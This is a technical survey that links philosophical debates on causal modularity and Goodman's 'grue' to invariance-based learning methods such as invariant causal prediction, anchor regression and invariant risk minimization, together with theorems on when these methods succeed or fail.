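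In *Modularity*, Cartwright (2001) argues that many causal systems are not modular. Her main target is the version of modularity in which each effect has a cause of its own. In a toaster, a lever moves the rack that holds the toast and also breaks the electric circuit. The rack is bolted to the lever, so while the toaster is intact, the rack moves exactly as the lever does and its motion cannot have a separate cause. She also imagines a device sealed in a vacuum, built so that nobody can get through the cover to affect one part without affecting them all. If modularity were a condition on causation, either such a device would be impossible or nothing inside it would cause anything.

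Daniel Hausman, who defends modularity, answers that the lever is only part of the cause. The complete cause also includes helping factors and the absence of disturbances, and two effects are unlikely to share all of these. Cartwright replies that the bolts are part of what gives this toaster its causal laws, not one more cause operating inside it. She adds that disturbances often destroy the relation between cause and effect instead of adding to the effect.

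She also denies that experimenters need modularity. Taking a medicine affects recovery both through the drug and through the patient's expectations. Doctors usually give a control group a similar-looking treatment and compare the results, rather than looking for a way to deliver the drug without changing expectations. If 30% more patients recover with the drug and 10% more with the dummy pill, and the two effects add up, the drug itself accounts for 20%.

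Hausman and Woodward tied modularity to the causal Markov condition, the principle that a variable is statistically independent of everything except its effects once its direct causes are fixed. In *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition* (1999), they argued that anyone who thinks causes can be used to manipulate their effects is committed to this condition. After Cartwright criticized them, they granted in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004) that she had exposed gaps in the argument and reconstructed it. They added in *Manipulation and the causal Markov condition* (2004) that violations of the condition would go against a widely shared expectation that correlations do not arise spontaneously. In *From metaphysics to method* (2006), Cartwright objected that the proof was invalid and that its premise was only that a relation is causal if it passes a certain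 test, not that causes can be used to manipulate their effects.

Her toaster example is a stronger objection than her sealed device. On Woodward's account, a causal claim requires only that there be a fact about what would happen under an intervention, whether or not anyone can carry it out. The sealed device is therefore no counterexample, since one can still ask what would happen if a single part inside it moved. In the toaster, someone could unbolt the rack and move it by hand, but whether the remaining laws would then stay the same depends on the toaster's design. If they don't, a change aimed at one mechanism also alters others. Comparisons across environments are hard to interpret in such a system, because the relation between the target and its causes may shift along with the spurious relations.

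### From "invariant" to "relevant"

An effect of the target, such as X₂ in the three-variable model, can be relevant for prediction as long as its relation to the target stays stable. A sailor can use a barometer to measure air pressure, unless some ports have faulty instruments. The reading does not help someone who wants to change the pressure, because moving the barometer's dial does not affect the pressure.

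Conversely, a cause can fail to be invariant. Suppose that an extra litre of water adds two centimetres to a plant's height in a sunny greenhouse and nothing in a dark shed. Watering causes growth in the greenhouse, but a learner that compares the two places without recording the light will find no constant relation and may discard watering as a feature. Even a constant effect can look variable, like the effect of price in Haavelmo's market. The effect of water would seem to differ between two nurseries if gardeners at only one of them added fertilizer whenever they watered. Woodward raises this kind of problem against an earlier proposal that the probability of an effect given one of its causes should not depend on how that cause came about. Recording the light in the first example and the fertilizer in the second would solve the problem.

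Sometimes discarding such a cause seems right. Knobe, in *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions*, describes Samantha, who lives in a deeply racist society. Her genes give her dark skin, people deny her an education because of it, and she cannot read. She would have learned to read if her genes had been different, but her genes make this difference only because of the racism. Knobe suggests that people hesitate to call her genes the cause because they ask whether the connection would hold without racism, and that they ask this because they judge racism to be wrong. Formally, racism plays the same role as sunlight does for the plant. The cases differ in the background conditions under which people think the relation ought to hold, and data from several environments cannot settle that.

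The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a more basic difficulty in the 1950s. He called a thing "grue" if someone examines it before a chosen future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two claims make different predictions about emeralds first examined after the date. We can define "bleen" the same way with the colours swapped. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would then need the date to define "green", so we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date.

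The same construction works for features. Suppose every photograph carries a date stamp and all the training photographs are from before 2030. Consider the feature "cow-shaped if the stamp is before 2030, and camel-shaped otherwise". It coincides with "cow-shaped" in every training environment, so its relation to the label is just as constant. More environments from before 2030 would not separate the two features. Interventions before 2030 would not either, just as painting an emerald blue today makes it neither green nor grue. Woodward's account doesn't exclude such predicates by their form, since he allows explanatory generalizations to mention particular times and places.

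A choice of predicates can also make a changing relation look constant. Suppose that half of the pictures from each country show cows. In the Irish pictures, 90% of cows and 10% of other animals stand on grass, while in the Indian pictures the same percentages stand on city streets. The relation between cows and grass then differs sharply between the countries. But if "home ground" means grass in Ireland and streets in India, an animal on home ground is a cow 90% of the time in both. A network that can tell which country a picture comes from could compute this feature, and it would count as invariant. It would be useless in a third country, where it is undefined.

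Goodman's own answer was that people should project predicates they have often used successfully before, such as "green". A newly trained network has no such record, so the predicates it projects must depend on which functions its architecture and training method favour.

### What a learner from pixels or text lacks

Woodward's examples start with variables such as water, fertilizer and height, but a learner trained on photographs starts with the brightness of individual pixels. Changing one pixel doesn't change the species of the animal in a photograph or its location. The variables on which interventions make sense are complicated functions of many pixels, and the learner has to find them before it can test which relations between them are invariant. A language model has the same problem with words, because the topic of a text and the attitude of its writer aren't individual words in the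 text.

The interventions also have to make sense, even if nobody can carry them out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we can ask how the tides would respond if someone moved the moon, because we can use Newton's theory to work out the answer. A variable whose values are "raven", "kitten" and "lizard" is a problem, because there is arguably no coherent idea of turning a raven into a lizard. The claim that being a raven causes blackness is therefore unclear, and a claim about the genes for pigment would be better. The label "cow or camel" is the same type of variable. One can avoid the problem by allowing any variable in a model to be set to any value, but then one must already have the model's equations to work out what follows.

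Changing the background is easier to understand, since a farmer can lead a cow onto a beach. But the learner has only existing pictures, and moving from Irish to Indian ones may change the ground, the breed of cow, the light and the camera together. Such a change breaks Woodward's fourth condition, and the learner may not be able to tell which of these things changed. An experimenter would rely on prior knowledge of the other causes, which a learner with only pixels and a label for each environment has to replace with assumptions.

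## Theorems on when invariance identifies the causal features

Finding causes is easier if the learner starts with meaningful variables, such as a pupil's test score or the activity of a gene, instead of pixels. Peters and colleagues developed invariant causal prediction (ICP) for this case. This statistical method uses data from several environments to test which sets of variables predict the target the same way in all of them.

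### Invariant causal prediction

ICP assumes that for some set S* of variables, the equation

Y = μ + β·X(S*) + ε

holds in every environment. Here X(S*) stands for the variables in S*, and μ and β are constants. The noise ε has the same distribution everywhere and is independent of the variables in S*. Everything else may vary. In a linear structural equation model without hidden common causes, the direct causes of Y form such a set, as long as no intervention acts on Y itself.

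The method has three steps:

1. For every subset of the variables, test the hypothesis that Y has the same linear relation to that subset, with the same noise, in every environment.
2. Keep the subsets for which the test does not reject the hypothesis.
3. Output the variables that belong to all of the kept subsets.

A quick version of the test fits one regression to the pooled data and checks whether its errors have the same mean and variance in each environment.

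The guarantee has a very short proof. Suppose each test rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most α, say 5%. The hypothesis for S* is true, so ICP keeps S* with probability at least 1 − α. Whenever it keeps S*, the variables common to all kept subsets must lie inside S*. Therefore

P(output ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α.

ICP may run thousands of tests, but its output can include a false cause only if it wrongly rejects S*. If ICP fails to reject a false hypothesis, it keeps an extra subset, which can remove variables from the output but cannot add any.

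The guarantee depends mainly on the assumption that the environments do not change the equation for Y. The environments need not be numerous or differ from each other, so the guarantee can hold even if the output is empty. The output is often too small. To see why, consider the chain X₁ → Y → X₂ with normally distributed noise. Suppose the noise in Y is fixed and there are two environments with plenty of data.

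| What differs between the environments | Subsets that ICP keeps | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | all four | nothing |
| The noise in X₂ | the empty set and {X₁} | nothing |
| The variance of X₁ | {X₁} and {X₁, X₂} | X₁ |
| Both | {X₁} | X₁ |

If only the noise in X₂ differs, ICP correctly rules out X₂ but does not determine whether X₁ is a cause. The distribution of Y is the same in both environments, so the empty set also passes the test.

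Peters and colleagues saw the same thing in data on 4,739 American pupils, where the target was whether a pupil later earned a bachelor's degree. They split the pupils into two environments by whether they lived more or less than ten miles from a four-year college. ICP kept 1,565 of the 8,192 possible subsets of the 13 variables. Only two variables, the pupil's test score and whether the father lacked a college degree, had a clear effect in all the kept subsets. Family income and the other variables may well matter too, but each was absent from at least one kept subset.

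ICP can fail to identify any causes even when experimenters intervene on every one. Suppose that Y = A + B + noise and B = −A + noise, where A and the noise in B have the same distribution, with mean zero. The sum A + B then equals the noise in B, and this remains true if an experimenter sets A to zero. If the experimenter sets B to zero instead, the sum equals A, which has the same distribution. The distribution of Y therefore never changes, so ICP returns the empty set.

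Peters and colleagues proved that in a linear model with normally distributed noise, invariant causal prediction (ICP) finds all the direct causes of Y, given unlimited data, if each variable other than Y is the only target of an intervention in at least one environment. The intervention must either set the variable to a value other than its usual mean or change its noise. Two environments are enough if the second changes the noise of all these variables at once, by independent random amounts. These theorems require interventions on the causes, which a researcher using existing data cannot arrange.

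In 100 simulated scenarios, ICP's rate of false selections stayed at or below 5%, while the rates of the other methods reached 40% or more. But ICP was the best at recovering the exact set of causes in only 23 scenarios, against 54 for LiNGAM, which relies on the noise not being normally distributed. Peters and colleagues also applied ICP to yeast, using 160 ordinary samples and 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. It predicted eight effects of one gene on another that they could check against deletions held back from the analysis. Six were correct, compared with a success rate of about 9% for random guessing and one or two out of eight for the rival methods. When they relaxed the requirement that the model fit the data well, ICP made 21 predictions, of which nine were correct.

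However, a partial list of causes may not give a stable predictor. If Y depends on A and B, and the relation between A and B differs across environments, the regression of Y on A alone will differ too. The number of subsets to test also doubles with each added variable, so 100 variables would require about 10³⁰ tests unless the researcher first narrows the candidates.

### Trading invariance for accuracy

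A predictor that uses only the causes may be needlessly cautious. It minimizes the worst-case risk if interventions on the other variables can be arbitrarily large, but real changes seldom are. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, propose a compromise. An anchor is an outside variable, such as the label of the environment, that produces some of the variation in the data. Anchor regression splits the prediction error into the part that the anchor predicts and the rest, and minimizes

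E[(rest)²] + γ·E[(part predicted by the anchor)²].

If the anchor is an environment label, the part of the error it predicts is the average error in that environment. With γ = 1, the method is ordinary least squares. As γ grows, the average error in each environment has to approach zero, and the method approaches instrumental-variables regression, which can recover the buyer's response to price in Haavelmo's market by using yesterday's price as the instrument.

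The chain X₁ → Y → X₂ shows the trade-off. Suppose X₁ and the noise in Y each have variance 10, the noise in X₂ has variance 1, and two equally common training environments shift X₂ by +1 and −1. The table gives the mean squared error in training and in new environments with larger shifts.

| γ | Weight on X₂ | Error in training | Error if X₂ shifts by 3 | Error if X₂ shifts by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
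| 1 | 0.83 | 1.7 | 7.2 | 70.4 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 3.2 | 5.0 | 25.6 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 8.3 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| unlimited | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

For moderate shifts, a predictor that partly relies on X₂ does better than either extreme. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that in a linear model, each γ above 1 gives the predictor that minimizes the worst-case risk over shifts up to a corresponding strength. This holds even if the anchor directly affects Y or a hidden variable, but the method then no longer identifies the causal coefficients.

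Anchor regression's most important assumption is that future changes are shifts of the kind the anchor produced in training, though possibly larger. If the training environments differ only in their variances, the average error in each is zero for any weights, so anchor regression gives the least-squares answer for every γ.

### An example that defeats the earlier methods

The three-variable model of Arjovsky and colleagues is an example. In the chain X₁ → Y → X₂, only the variance σ² of the noise in X₁ and Y changes between environments, from 10 to 20. Only the regression of Y on its cause, X₁, keeps the same weight in both.

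A short derivation shows why the weights change when X₁ and X₂ are both available. The difference X₂ − X₁ consists of the noise in Y, with variance σ², plus the noise in X₂, with variance 1. The best estimate of the noise in Y is therefore the fraction σ²/(σ² + 1) of this difference, and the prediction is

X₁ + σ²/(σ² + 1)·(X₂ − X₁).

The weight on X₂ is therefore σ²/(σ² + 1), and X₁ gets the remaining 1/(σ² + 1).

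The regression on X₁ alone has the same weight in both environments, but its errors have variance 10 in one and 20 in the other, so ICP rejects X₁. It also rejects every other subset and therefore identifies no causal features. ICP assumes that the noise in Y stays the same across environments, but the change in σ² alters it.

Minimizing the largest error over the training environments also fails. For weights b₁ and b₂, the error is

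σ²·[(1 − b₁ − b₂)² + (1 − b₂)²] + b₂²,

which is never smaller at σ² = 20 than at σ² = 10. The method therefore chooses the best weights for σ² = 20 and puts 0.952 on X₂, slightly more than the 15/16 that ERM gives it. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, minimizing the largest training error amounts to minimizing some weighted average of the training errors. No such average removes X₂ here.

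### The objective of invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimization (IRM) to handle such cases, and also to learn the features instead of choosing them from a list. Write R_e for the risk in environment e, Φ for the representation and w for the classifier that acts on it. IRM solves the problem

minimize Σ_e R_e(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to the constraint that w is the best possible classifier on Φ in every training environment.

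For squared error and cross-entropy, the best classifier is the expected target given the features. The constraint therefore requires this expectation to be invariant across the training environments. The variance of Y given the features may change, so X₁ satisfies the constraint in the example. Ignoring the inputs also satisfies it, because Y has mean zero in both environments, but minimizing the objective selects X₁ because its error is lower.

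The problem is hard to solve directly because every time the learner adjusts Φ, it has to find the best classifier in each environment again to check the constraint. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore derived a simpler version, IRMv1.

### From IRM to IRMv1

They began by replacing the constraint with a penalty. The learner now minimizes

Σ_e [R_e(w ∘ Φ) + λ·D(w, Φ, e)],

where D measures how far w is from the best classifier in environment e, and the number λ sets the importance of invariance relative to accuracy.

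Defining D as the squared distance between w and the best linear classifier in each environment works badly in the three-variable model. Take the representation (X₁, c·X₂), where c scales X₂, and let w = (1, 0). With σ² = 10, the best classifier is (1/11, 10/(11c)), because a small c needs a large weight to compensate. The squared distance is therefore 0.83·(1 + 1/c²), which is 1.7 at c = 1, 83 at c = 0.1 and over 8,000 at c = 0.01. It drops to zero only at exactly c = 0, so a learner that improves Φ in small steps would be pushed away from the right answer, c = 0.

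The distance explodes because the formula for the best classifier involves inverting a matrix. One can avoid the inversion by checking whether w satisfies the equations that define the least-squares solution:

D = ‖E_e[Φ(X)Φ(X)ᵀ]·w − E_e[Φ(X)·Y]‖².

In the example this equals 100c², which falls smoothly to zero as c does.

The learner can still shrink this penalty without changing its predictions. For example, multiplying the features by 0.1 and the classifier by 10 reduces the penalty to a hundredth of its value, and repeating this makes it arbitrarily small. Arjovsky and colleagues prevented this by fixing w in advance and training only Φ. This loses nothing, because Φ can absorb any change that the learner would have made to w.

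They also showed that for linear predictors, w can be the single number 1. The representation then outputs the prediction itself. If this prediction is invariant, multiplying it by a constant can't reduce the error in any environment, so the derivative of the risk with respect to the multiplier must be zero when the multiplier is 1. For squared error, the square of this derivative is the previous penalty up to a constant factor, but one can also compute it for other losses. The result is IRMv1:

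minimize Σ_e [R_e(Φ) + λ·‖∇_w R_e(w·Φ)‖² at w = 1] over Φ.

At the example's ERM solution, with weights 1/16 and 15/16, the derivative used in the IRMv1 penalty is about +0.59 in the environment with σ² = 10, where smaller predictions would be better, and about −0.59 in the other, where larger predictions would be better. The two cancel when ERM pools the data, but IRMv1 squares each one before adding them, so the penalty is positive.

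In this example, one can find every linear predictor with zero penalty. The derivative for weights b₁ and b₂ is zero when

σ²·(s² + b₂² − s − b₂) + b₂² = 0, where s = b₁ + b₂.

With one environment, the solutions form an ellipse. But if the equation holds for two values of σ², the bracket and b₂ must both be zero, so s = 0 or s = 1. This leaves only the predictor that always predicts zero and the one that uses X₁ alone. Their training errors, summed over the environments, are 60 and 30, so IRM selects the predictor that uses X₁.

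The predictor based on X₁ has a lower IRMv1 objective than the ERM solution only when λ exceeds about 41, because the ERM solution has a total training error of only 1.9 and a total penalty of 0.69. Training may also stop at the wrong solution, because the predictors with zero penalty need not be connected to one another.

For nonlinear models, zero penalty shows only that rescaling the predictions would not reduce the error. Arjovsky and colleagues left open whether some non-invariant predictors could have both zero penalty and low error, and later work found such predictors.

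### The linear theorem

Two environments were enough in the example. For linear models in general, Arjovsky and colleagues proved a theorem about when invariance across the training environments extends to all environments. They assume that

Y = β·Z₁ + ε and X = S(Z₁, Z₂).

The learner sees only X, a d-dimensional linear mixture of Z₁ and Z₂. Some linear map can recover Z₁ from X. The noise ε has mean zero and is independent of Z₁, but it may be correlated with Z₂ in any way, and this correlation may change between environments. For instance, Z₁ could contain the causes of Y and Z₂ its effects.

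Let Φ be a linear representation of rank r, which means that it keeps r independent directions of the input. The training environments are in "linear general position" of degree r if they meet two requirements:

- There are more than d − r + d/r of them.
- For every nonzero vector x, the vectors q_e = E_e[XXᵀ]x − E_e[Xε], one from each environment, span more than d − r dimensions.

By the theorem, if these conditions hold, a classifier on Φ that is optimal in every training environment gives an invariant predictor across all environments.

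The proof is by contradiction. Let x be the difference between the weights of the learned predictor and those of the correct one, β·Z₁, and suppose x is not zero. Then the vectors q_e span more than d − r dimensions. But if the classifier is optimal in every training environment, Φ must send each q_e to zero, and a map of rank r sends only d − r dimensions to zero. So x must be zero, and the learned predictor is the correct one.

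The required number of environments depends heavily on the rank. With 20 input dimensions, it is 40 for rank 1, 13 for rank 10 and 4 for rank 18. But a learner can't always choose a high rank, because an invariant representation must discard every direction in which the input is correlated with ε. If spurious features correlated with ε fill ten of the 20 dimensions, the rank is at most ten.

This number of environments is sufficient but not always necessary. For the three-variable model, with d = 2 and r = 1, the theorem requires four environments, but two are enough. In simulations with ten causal and ten spurious dimensions, Arjovsky and colleagues used only three environments, and IRM still recovered the weights more accurately than ERM or ICP in all eight setups. Lower bounds for other linear models show that so few environments are not always enough.

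The general position assumption ensures that the training environments are informative. It holds for all choices of the matrices E_e[XXᵀ] except a set of measure zero, but real environments are not random choices of matrices, so they can still violate it. For example, if all the hospitals in a study use the same scanner, comparing them can't show which features depend on the scanner.

The theorem also assumes that Y = β·Z₁ + ε holds in all environments. In Haavelmo's terms, it assumes that an autonomous relation exists and shows how a learner can find it.

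Arjovsky and colleagues tried to extend the result to nonlinear models. They expected each environment's constraint to remove one degree of freedom from the possible representations, so that enough diverse environments would leave only the invariant predictor. But they could not formulate a nonlinear version of general position and prove that it almost always holds. The theorem therefore does not cover neural networks, the main intended use of IRM.

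### When IRM minimizes the worst-case risk

Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, proved a result that covers nonlinear representations. They divide the input into a stable part X₁ and a remainder X₂, each of which may contain many variables. Their set of environments contains every joint distribution in which Y has one fixed distribution given X₁. Their definition of invariance requires the whole distribution of Y given the features to stay the same across environments, not just its mean.

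For squared error, they prove that any solution of the IRM problem minimizes the worst-case risk under four conditions:

- Every continuous representation that is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all environments.
- Between them, the training environments cover all possible values of X₁.
- The representation has more dimensions than X₁.
- The probability density of Y given X₁ is continuous.

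The proof first shows that the expected value of Y given X₁ minimizes worst-case risk. Replacing X₂ in any environment with values independent of X₁ and Y gives another allowed environment, where X₂ is useless and no predictor can do better than the expected value given X₁. That predictor ignores X₂, so its error is the same in both environments. Any other predictor therefore has at least as high a worst-case risk.

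Next, Toyota and Fukumizu show that a representation that is invariant across all environments depends only on X₁. Suppose that for an animal of a given shape, the representation has one value on grass and another on sand. Since the shape does not fully determine the label, there is an allowed environment where all such animals labeled "cow" are on grass and the others are on sand, and another where the cows are on sand and the others are on grass. Animals with the grass value are then always labeled "cow" in one environment and never in the other, so the representation is not invariant. IRM can therefore choose only among functions of X₁, and the one with the lowest training error is the best predictor.

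For classification, the theorem replaces the continuity condition with the requirement that at least two labels are possible for every value of X₁. Colored MNIST meets this requirement because its labels are noisy, but photographs of animals do not if the animal's shape determines the label.

The theorem relies almost entirely on the condition that training invariance implies invariance everywhere. This comes close to assuming an answer to whether invariance in training carries over to other environments. Toyota and Fukumizu acknowledge that the condition does not hold in general, and they leave to future work which training environments would satisfy it in their setting. The "home ground" feature of the Irish and Indian pictures violates it, provided that a continuous representation can tell the two countries' pictures apart. The condition about X₁ is also demanding because it requires the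 training data to cover every value of the stable features, so the theorem provides no guarantee for an animal with an unfamiliar shape.

### Modelling the spurious variables

Two papers from 2026 return to data with known variables and make stronger assumptions about how the data arise. ICP uses differences between environments only to reject sets of variables. Zhang, Shen and Zhang (2026), in *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression*, also model the differences themselves. They assign each variable x_j one of two roles:

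- An invariant variable helps determine Y, with one coefficient β_j for all environments.
- A spurious variable is an effect of Y, with x_j = μ_j(e) + α_j(e)·Y + noise, where the coefficients may differ between environments.

No variable can have both roles. The method starts with a prior probability for each role and updates it by how well that role explains the data. If a variable's relation to Y varies a lot, that is evidence for the spurious role, because that role explains the variation better.

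Zhang and colleagues prove that the probability assigned to the true set of invariant variables approaches one as the data grow, even with a fixed number of environments. The environments must differ enough to distinguish the true set from every alternative. For instance, leaving out a true cause must noticeably change the mean or variance of what remains unexplained. The result depends mostly on assuming a linear model in which each variable is either invariant or spurious. Spurious variables may depend on the invariant ones as well as on Y, but only weakly compared with their dependence on Y.

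The model can sometimes separate causes from effects even in identical environments. The chain X₁ → Y → X₂ and the fork X₁ ← Y → X₂ can fit the same normally distributed data, so one cause and one effect are indistinguishable. But the model assumes that the causes of Y are independent, whereas two effects of Y are correlated because they share a cause. This difference makes two or more causes recognizable. In simulations with identical environments, the method rarely found the true set when there was one cause, however much data it had, but it succeeded with two or three causes given enough data.

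The method can therefore reject a variable whose relation to Y never changes. Zhang and colleagues intend this, since they want to know which variables take part in the mechanism behind Y. For someone who only wants to predict Y, the method may discard a reliable measurement.

In the simulations, adding an environment in which all the spurious effects had the opposite sign helped much more than adding one identical to the first. Three environments with 25 observations each could give better results than two identical environments with 50 each, despite the smaller total. In a comparison with ten variables, two of which were causes of Y, the method identified exactly those two more often than ICP and the other methods tested. This comparison favoured the method because the simulated spurious variables were all effects of Y, as its model assumes.

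The method may include variables unrelated to Y among the invariant ones, because the absence of a relation is also stable across environments. Zhang and colleagues prove that the method still finds all the true causes and excludes the spurious variables. They recommend then using an ordinary variable-selection method to remove the unrelated variables.

### Causal graphs from three environments

Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *Causal learning with the invariance principle*, drop the assumption of linearity and try to recover the whole causal graph, not just the causes of one target. They assume that every variable is a function of its direct causes and its own noise, and that only the noise distributions change between environments, not the functions. They prove that a base environment and two others are enough to identify the graph, no matter how many variables it contains.

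The proof compares the slope of the log probability density with respect to each variable across environments. Take two variables, where X₁ causes X₂. Let D₁ be the difference in the slope with respect to X₂ between the base environment and the first additional one, and let D₂ be the same difference for the second. Both differences contain a factor that depends on the function for X₂, but this factor is the same in every environment, so it cancels when D₁ is divided by D₂. The ratio then depends only on the noise in X₂, which is independent of X₁. The corresponding ratio for X₁ depends on both noises and is not independent of X₂. A test of independence can therefore identify the last variable in the causal order. Removing that variable and repeating the procedure gives the rest of the order.

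The theorem requires that the noise be recoverable from the observed variables, that the graph have no cycles, and that no exact coincidence hide a dependence. Montagna and Locatello say that their extension of the theorem to claims about what would have happened in individual cases relies mainly on the absence of cycles and of hidden common causes. The environments must also change the noise of every variable. The three-variable example fails this condition because the noise in X₂ always has variance 1.

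Montagna and Locatello tested the idea on simulated graphs of three to 20 variables, with 3,000 observations per environment and no hidden common causes. They present their algorithm mainly as a check on the theory. On a scale where 0 means a correct causal order and 1 the worst possible one, it scored about 0.1 for three variables and 0.3 for 20. Four established methods that use only one environment did no better than a random order.

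Even a correct graph does not guarantee that the causes of a target form an invariant feature. Suppose Y = X₁ + noise, and the mean of the noise moves from 0 to 2 in a new environment. The function for Y stays the same, as the theorem requires, and X₁ is still the only cause of Y. But the expected value of Y given X₁ is now two units higher, so a predictor fitted to the old environments will be too low by two units on average.

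## Theorems on when invariance-based training fails

The linear theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues gives a number of environments that is enough for IRM to succeed. Later theorems and counterexamples cover smaller numbers of environments and neural networks, which that theorem doesn't, and they describe four kinds of failure. The training data may not distinguish invariant from spurious features. Even with perfect data, features may satisfy the invariance criterion in the training environments but fail in others. Predictors may satisfy IRMv1 and similar relaxations but violate the criterion. Finding the invariant features may also take too much computation, even when the data determine them.

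### Too few environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyse a classification problem in which the label Y is 1 or −1 with fixed probabilities. The label is related to two groups of normally distributed features:

- The invariant features have mean Y·μ_c and variance σ_c², which are the same in every environment.
- The d_e spurious features have mean Y·μ_e and variance σ_e², which may differ between environments.

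The learner's input is a function of all these features, and one could in principle recover the features from it. The learner has unlimited data from E training environments, so small samples cannot cause any failure.

If the function is linear and E is greater than d_e, every linear representation that satisfies IRM's constraint ignores the spurious features, apart from degenerate cases. If E is instead at most d_e and the means μ_e are linearly independent, some representation satisfies the constraint, uses spurious features and gives a lower training error than the best invariant predictor. IRM then produces a predictor that relies on spurious features.

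For example, take two independent spurious features with variance 1. Their means are 2Y and Y in the first environment, and Y and 2Y in the second. Each feature's relation to the label changes, but their sum has mean 3Y and variance 2 in both environments. The best predictor of the label from the sum is therefore the same in both, so it satisfies IRM's constraint. When the labels are equally common, this predictor is right about 98% of the time. If the only invariant feature has mean Y and variance 1, the invariant predictor is right 84% of the time, so IRM selects the sum instead. In a new environment where the means are −Y and −2Y, the predictor based on the sum is right less than 2% of the time.

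Finding such a combination means solving one equation per environment, with one adjustable weight per spurious feature. A solution exists if there are at least as many weights as equations, but a third environment would normally rule out the sum in the example. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a purely spurious predictor can beat the invariant one in every training environment where the combined spurious signal is strong enough. This is most likely when there are many more spurious features than environments, which the researchers expect for complex data such as images.

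Collecting more environments fixes the problem, but the number needed can be very large. With ten invariant and ten spurious dimensions, the theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues guarantees success with 13 environments. In the model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, the minimum sufficient number is 11. A photograph could have thousands of spurious dimensions.

Far fewer environments are enough if they vary in a regular way. Kamath and colleagues consider families of environments that depend on a parameter θ, with finitely many possible inputs and labels. Suppose the probability of each combination of input and label is an analytic function of θ, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. Then almost any two environments have the same invariant predictors as the whole family. An analytic function of one variable is either constant or takes any given value only at isolated points,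 so if a relation changes anywhere in the family, it will almost certainly differ between two environments picked at random.

Continuity alone does not guarantee that the training environments reveal every relation that changes in other environments. Kamath and colleagues construct a family of environments that varies continuously with a parameter θ between 0 and 1 but changes direction at θ = ¼. A learner with data from every environment below ¼ can't tell whether the remaining environments continue the pattern or depart from it.

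### Environments that differ too little

Many environments may also be uninformative because they are nearly alike. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure environment diversity with a number γ. For given values of the invariant features, one calculates the expected value of each spurious feature in each environment and finds the feature for which this varies most. In symbols,

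γ² = E[max_j (range over environments of E_e[X_j | X_inv])²],

where X_inv stands for the invariant features and X_j for a spurious one. If environments differ only by shifting the means of the spurious features, γ is the largest shift between any two environments in any one feature.

Their main statistical result is for a linear model with normally distributed noise, in which each spurious feature is an effect of the target and the strength of the effect depends on the environment. Suppose k of the d dimensions are invariant and there are |E| environments. The critical number of observations per environment is

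n* = C·k(d − k)/(|E|·γ²),

where C depends on the noise and on how well-behaved the data are. The factor k(d − k) is the number of quantities needed to specify a k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space. With fewer than half of n* observations, no method can reliably find the invariant subspace. With more than twice n*, some method can, and its squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Halving γ quadruples the amount of data required. If the effects on the spurious features are identical in all environments, no amount of data is enough.

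γ measures one feature at a time, so a large γ alone does not guarantee success. In the example with two spurious features, both means differ between the environments, but the mean of their sum does not. The theorem therefore also assumes that the environments change every direction in the space of spurious features by an amount comparable to γ. This requires at least one more environment than there are spurious dimensions, which matches the threshold of Rosenfeld and colleagues. Under these assumptions, greater diversity reduces the data needed from each environment, but not the number of environments needed.

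In practice, diversity may help even when this condition fails. Zhou and colleagues ran simulations with 4 invariant features, 16 spurious ones and only 4 environments. The spurious features were separate variables rather than unknown mixtures. Raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of invariant features selected from 20% to 100%. On Colored MNIST, raising γ from 0 to 0.8 increased IRM's accuracy on the worst-performing group from 61% to 84%. ERM's accuracy rose almost as much, from 54% to 76%, so most of this improvement came from better data rather than from IRM.

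These theorems are a reason to check how diverse the environments are before blaming the algorithm. For each feature that an ordinary network has learned, one computes the feature's correlation with the label in every environment and takes the range of those correlations. If the median range across features is small, data from a different kind of environment will usually help more than extra data from similar ones.

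Random sampling causes the opposite problem by making even an invariant relation appear to vary slightly across environments. Kamath and colleagues illustrate this with three environments of the two-bit version of Colored MNIST. If the digit bit is wrong in exactly 25% of cases in every environment, IRM finds the predictor that uses it. But if the observed rates are 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, as they might be in finite samples, the version of IRM with linear classifiers returns the predictor that always outputs zero. One fix is to tolerate small departures from invariance. IRMv1 does this when its penalty weight λ is moderate, but how to do it for the full IRM problem remains open.

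### Data without environment labels

Many datasets do not record which environment each example came from. Several methods try to infer this from the inputs and labels, but Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that it is impossible without further assumptions. They give two processes that could both have produced the same data:

| | First process | Second process |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature | Shape, which matches the label in 75% of cases | Colour, which matches the label in 85% of cases |
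| Spurious feature | Colour, which matches in 80% and 90% | Shape, which matches in 80% and 70% |

If the two environments are equally large, shape matches the pooled labels in 75% of cases and colour in 85%, whichever process generated the data. In both processes, shape and colour also match the label independently of each other, so the pooled distributions are identical. An algorithm given only inputs and labels must treat the two processes the same way, so it will rely on a spurious feature in at least one of them. Lin and colleagues prove that the same problem arises for any pooled distribution in which a spurious feature is related to the target.

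An experiment on a version of Colored MNIST that follows the second process confirmed this. EIIL, which infers environments with the help of an ordinary trained model, reached 67% test accuracy on the original Colored MNIST and 18% on the new version. IRM, which had the environment labels, reached 66% and 85%. EIIL works on the original version because it assumes that an ordinary trained model relies mainly on the spurious feature, which is true there.

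Lin and colleagues propose using additional information, such as when or where each example was recorded. Their method, ZIN, uses this information to learn to divide the data so that the relations the model relies on vary as much as possible between the parts. At the same time, it trains the model to avoid relations that vary. This can succeed only if the additional information is connected to whatever changes the spurious relation. For example, dates don't help if the relation differs between hospitals and every hospital contributed data throughout the period.

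### When the wrong features satisfy the criterion

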